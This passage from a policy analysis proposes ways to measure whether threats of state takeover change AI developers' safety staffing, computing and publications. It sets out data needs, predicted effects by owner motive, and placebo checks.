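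The threat of 24 February to use the Defense Production Act was closer to a takeover, but it directly affected only Anthropic. With only one developer exposed, a convincing result is almost impossible. In a comparison of six developers, Anthropic would have a 17% chance of showing the largest fall by luck. If three of the six were exposed, there would be 20 ways to pick the three, so the chance that the exposed group showed the largest fall by luck would be 5%. Studying thousands of employees would not solve this, because everyone at a company experiences the same decisions.

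A surprise vote in Congress might work better. Researchers could compare companies just above the $200 million sales threshold in Sanders's bill with companies just below it. That comparison would include more companies, though few would be training frontier models, and some might hold down their reported sales to escape the bill.

Researchers would need three kinds of data for at least a year before the announcement and two years after it:

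- **Staff moves.** Monthly numbers of people on each safety team, with hires, transfers and departures. Public career profiles show many of the departures, but only company records show transfers. Researchers should count unfilled posts as well, because some staff may leave to avoid working for the state even if the budget has not changed.
- **Computing shares.** The processor time that each project used, from the company's internal logs. These are the best measure of hidden work and the hardest to get. Someone who doesn't know the company or the date should decide which projects count as safety work.
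- **Publications.** Papers and test reports, sorted by topic and by when the research began. They are easy to collect but appear months after the work.

The table gives the changes that each prediction implies at exposed developers, compared with the others.

| Measure | If owners mainly expect to lose the company | If owners mainly want to reassure officials |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for long-term alignment | Falls | Little change, unless visible work displaces it |
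| Staff on tests, audits and safeguards | Little change | Rises |
| Safety's share of all research computing and staff | Falls | Rises |

If spending on long-term alignment fell while spending on testing rose, both motives would probably be influencing developers, and total safety spending would show which was stronger. Publication counts alone could mislead, because a developer may publish existing research so that it survives a state takeover, which would look like extra effort. Comparing publications with the processor time used for safety research would help distinguish new work from the release of old work.

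Another check is to compare how developers respond to news of an unpaid seizure and to news of a purchase at full value. If owners are reacting to the money they would lose, news of an unpaid seizure should change safety work more. Similar responses would suggest that managers care more about losing control than about losing money, or that something else in the news caused the change.

The researchers should also apply the same method to dates when the risk of a takeover did not change. OpenAI lost about half its safety staff in 2024 without any news affecting that risk, so a method that found a "takeover effect" in that year would be unreliable.

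Outsiders can't reconstruct old computing logs, so a company would have to start keeping them in a usable form before the next announcement. METR's staff already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and the auditors due under the accord could collect the same records at Google, Meta and xAI. The companies would have to agree, because the accord's published terms don't require them to share figures on staff or computing.
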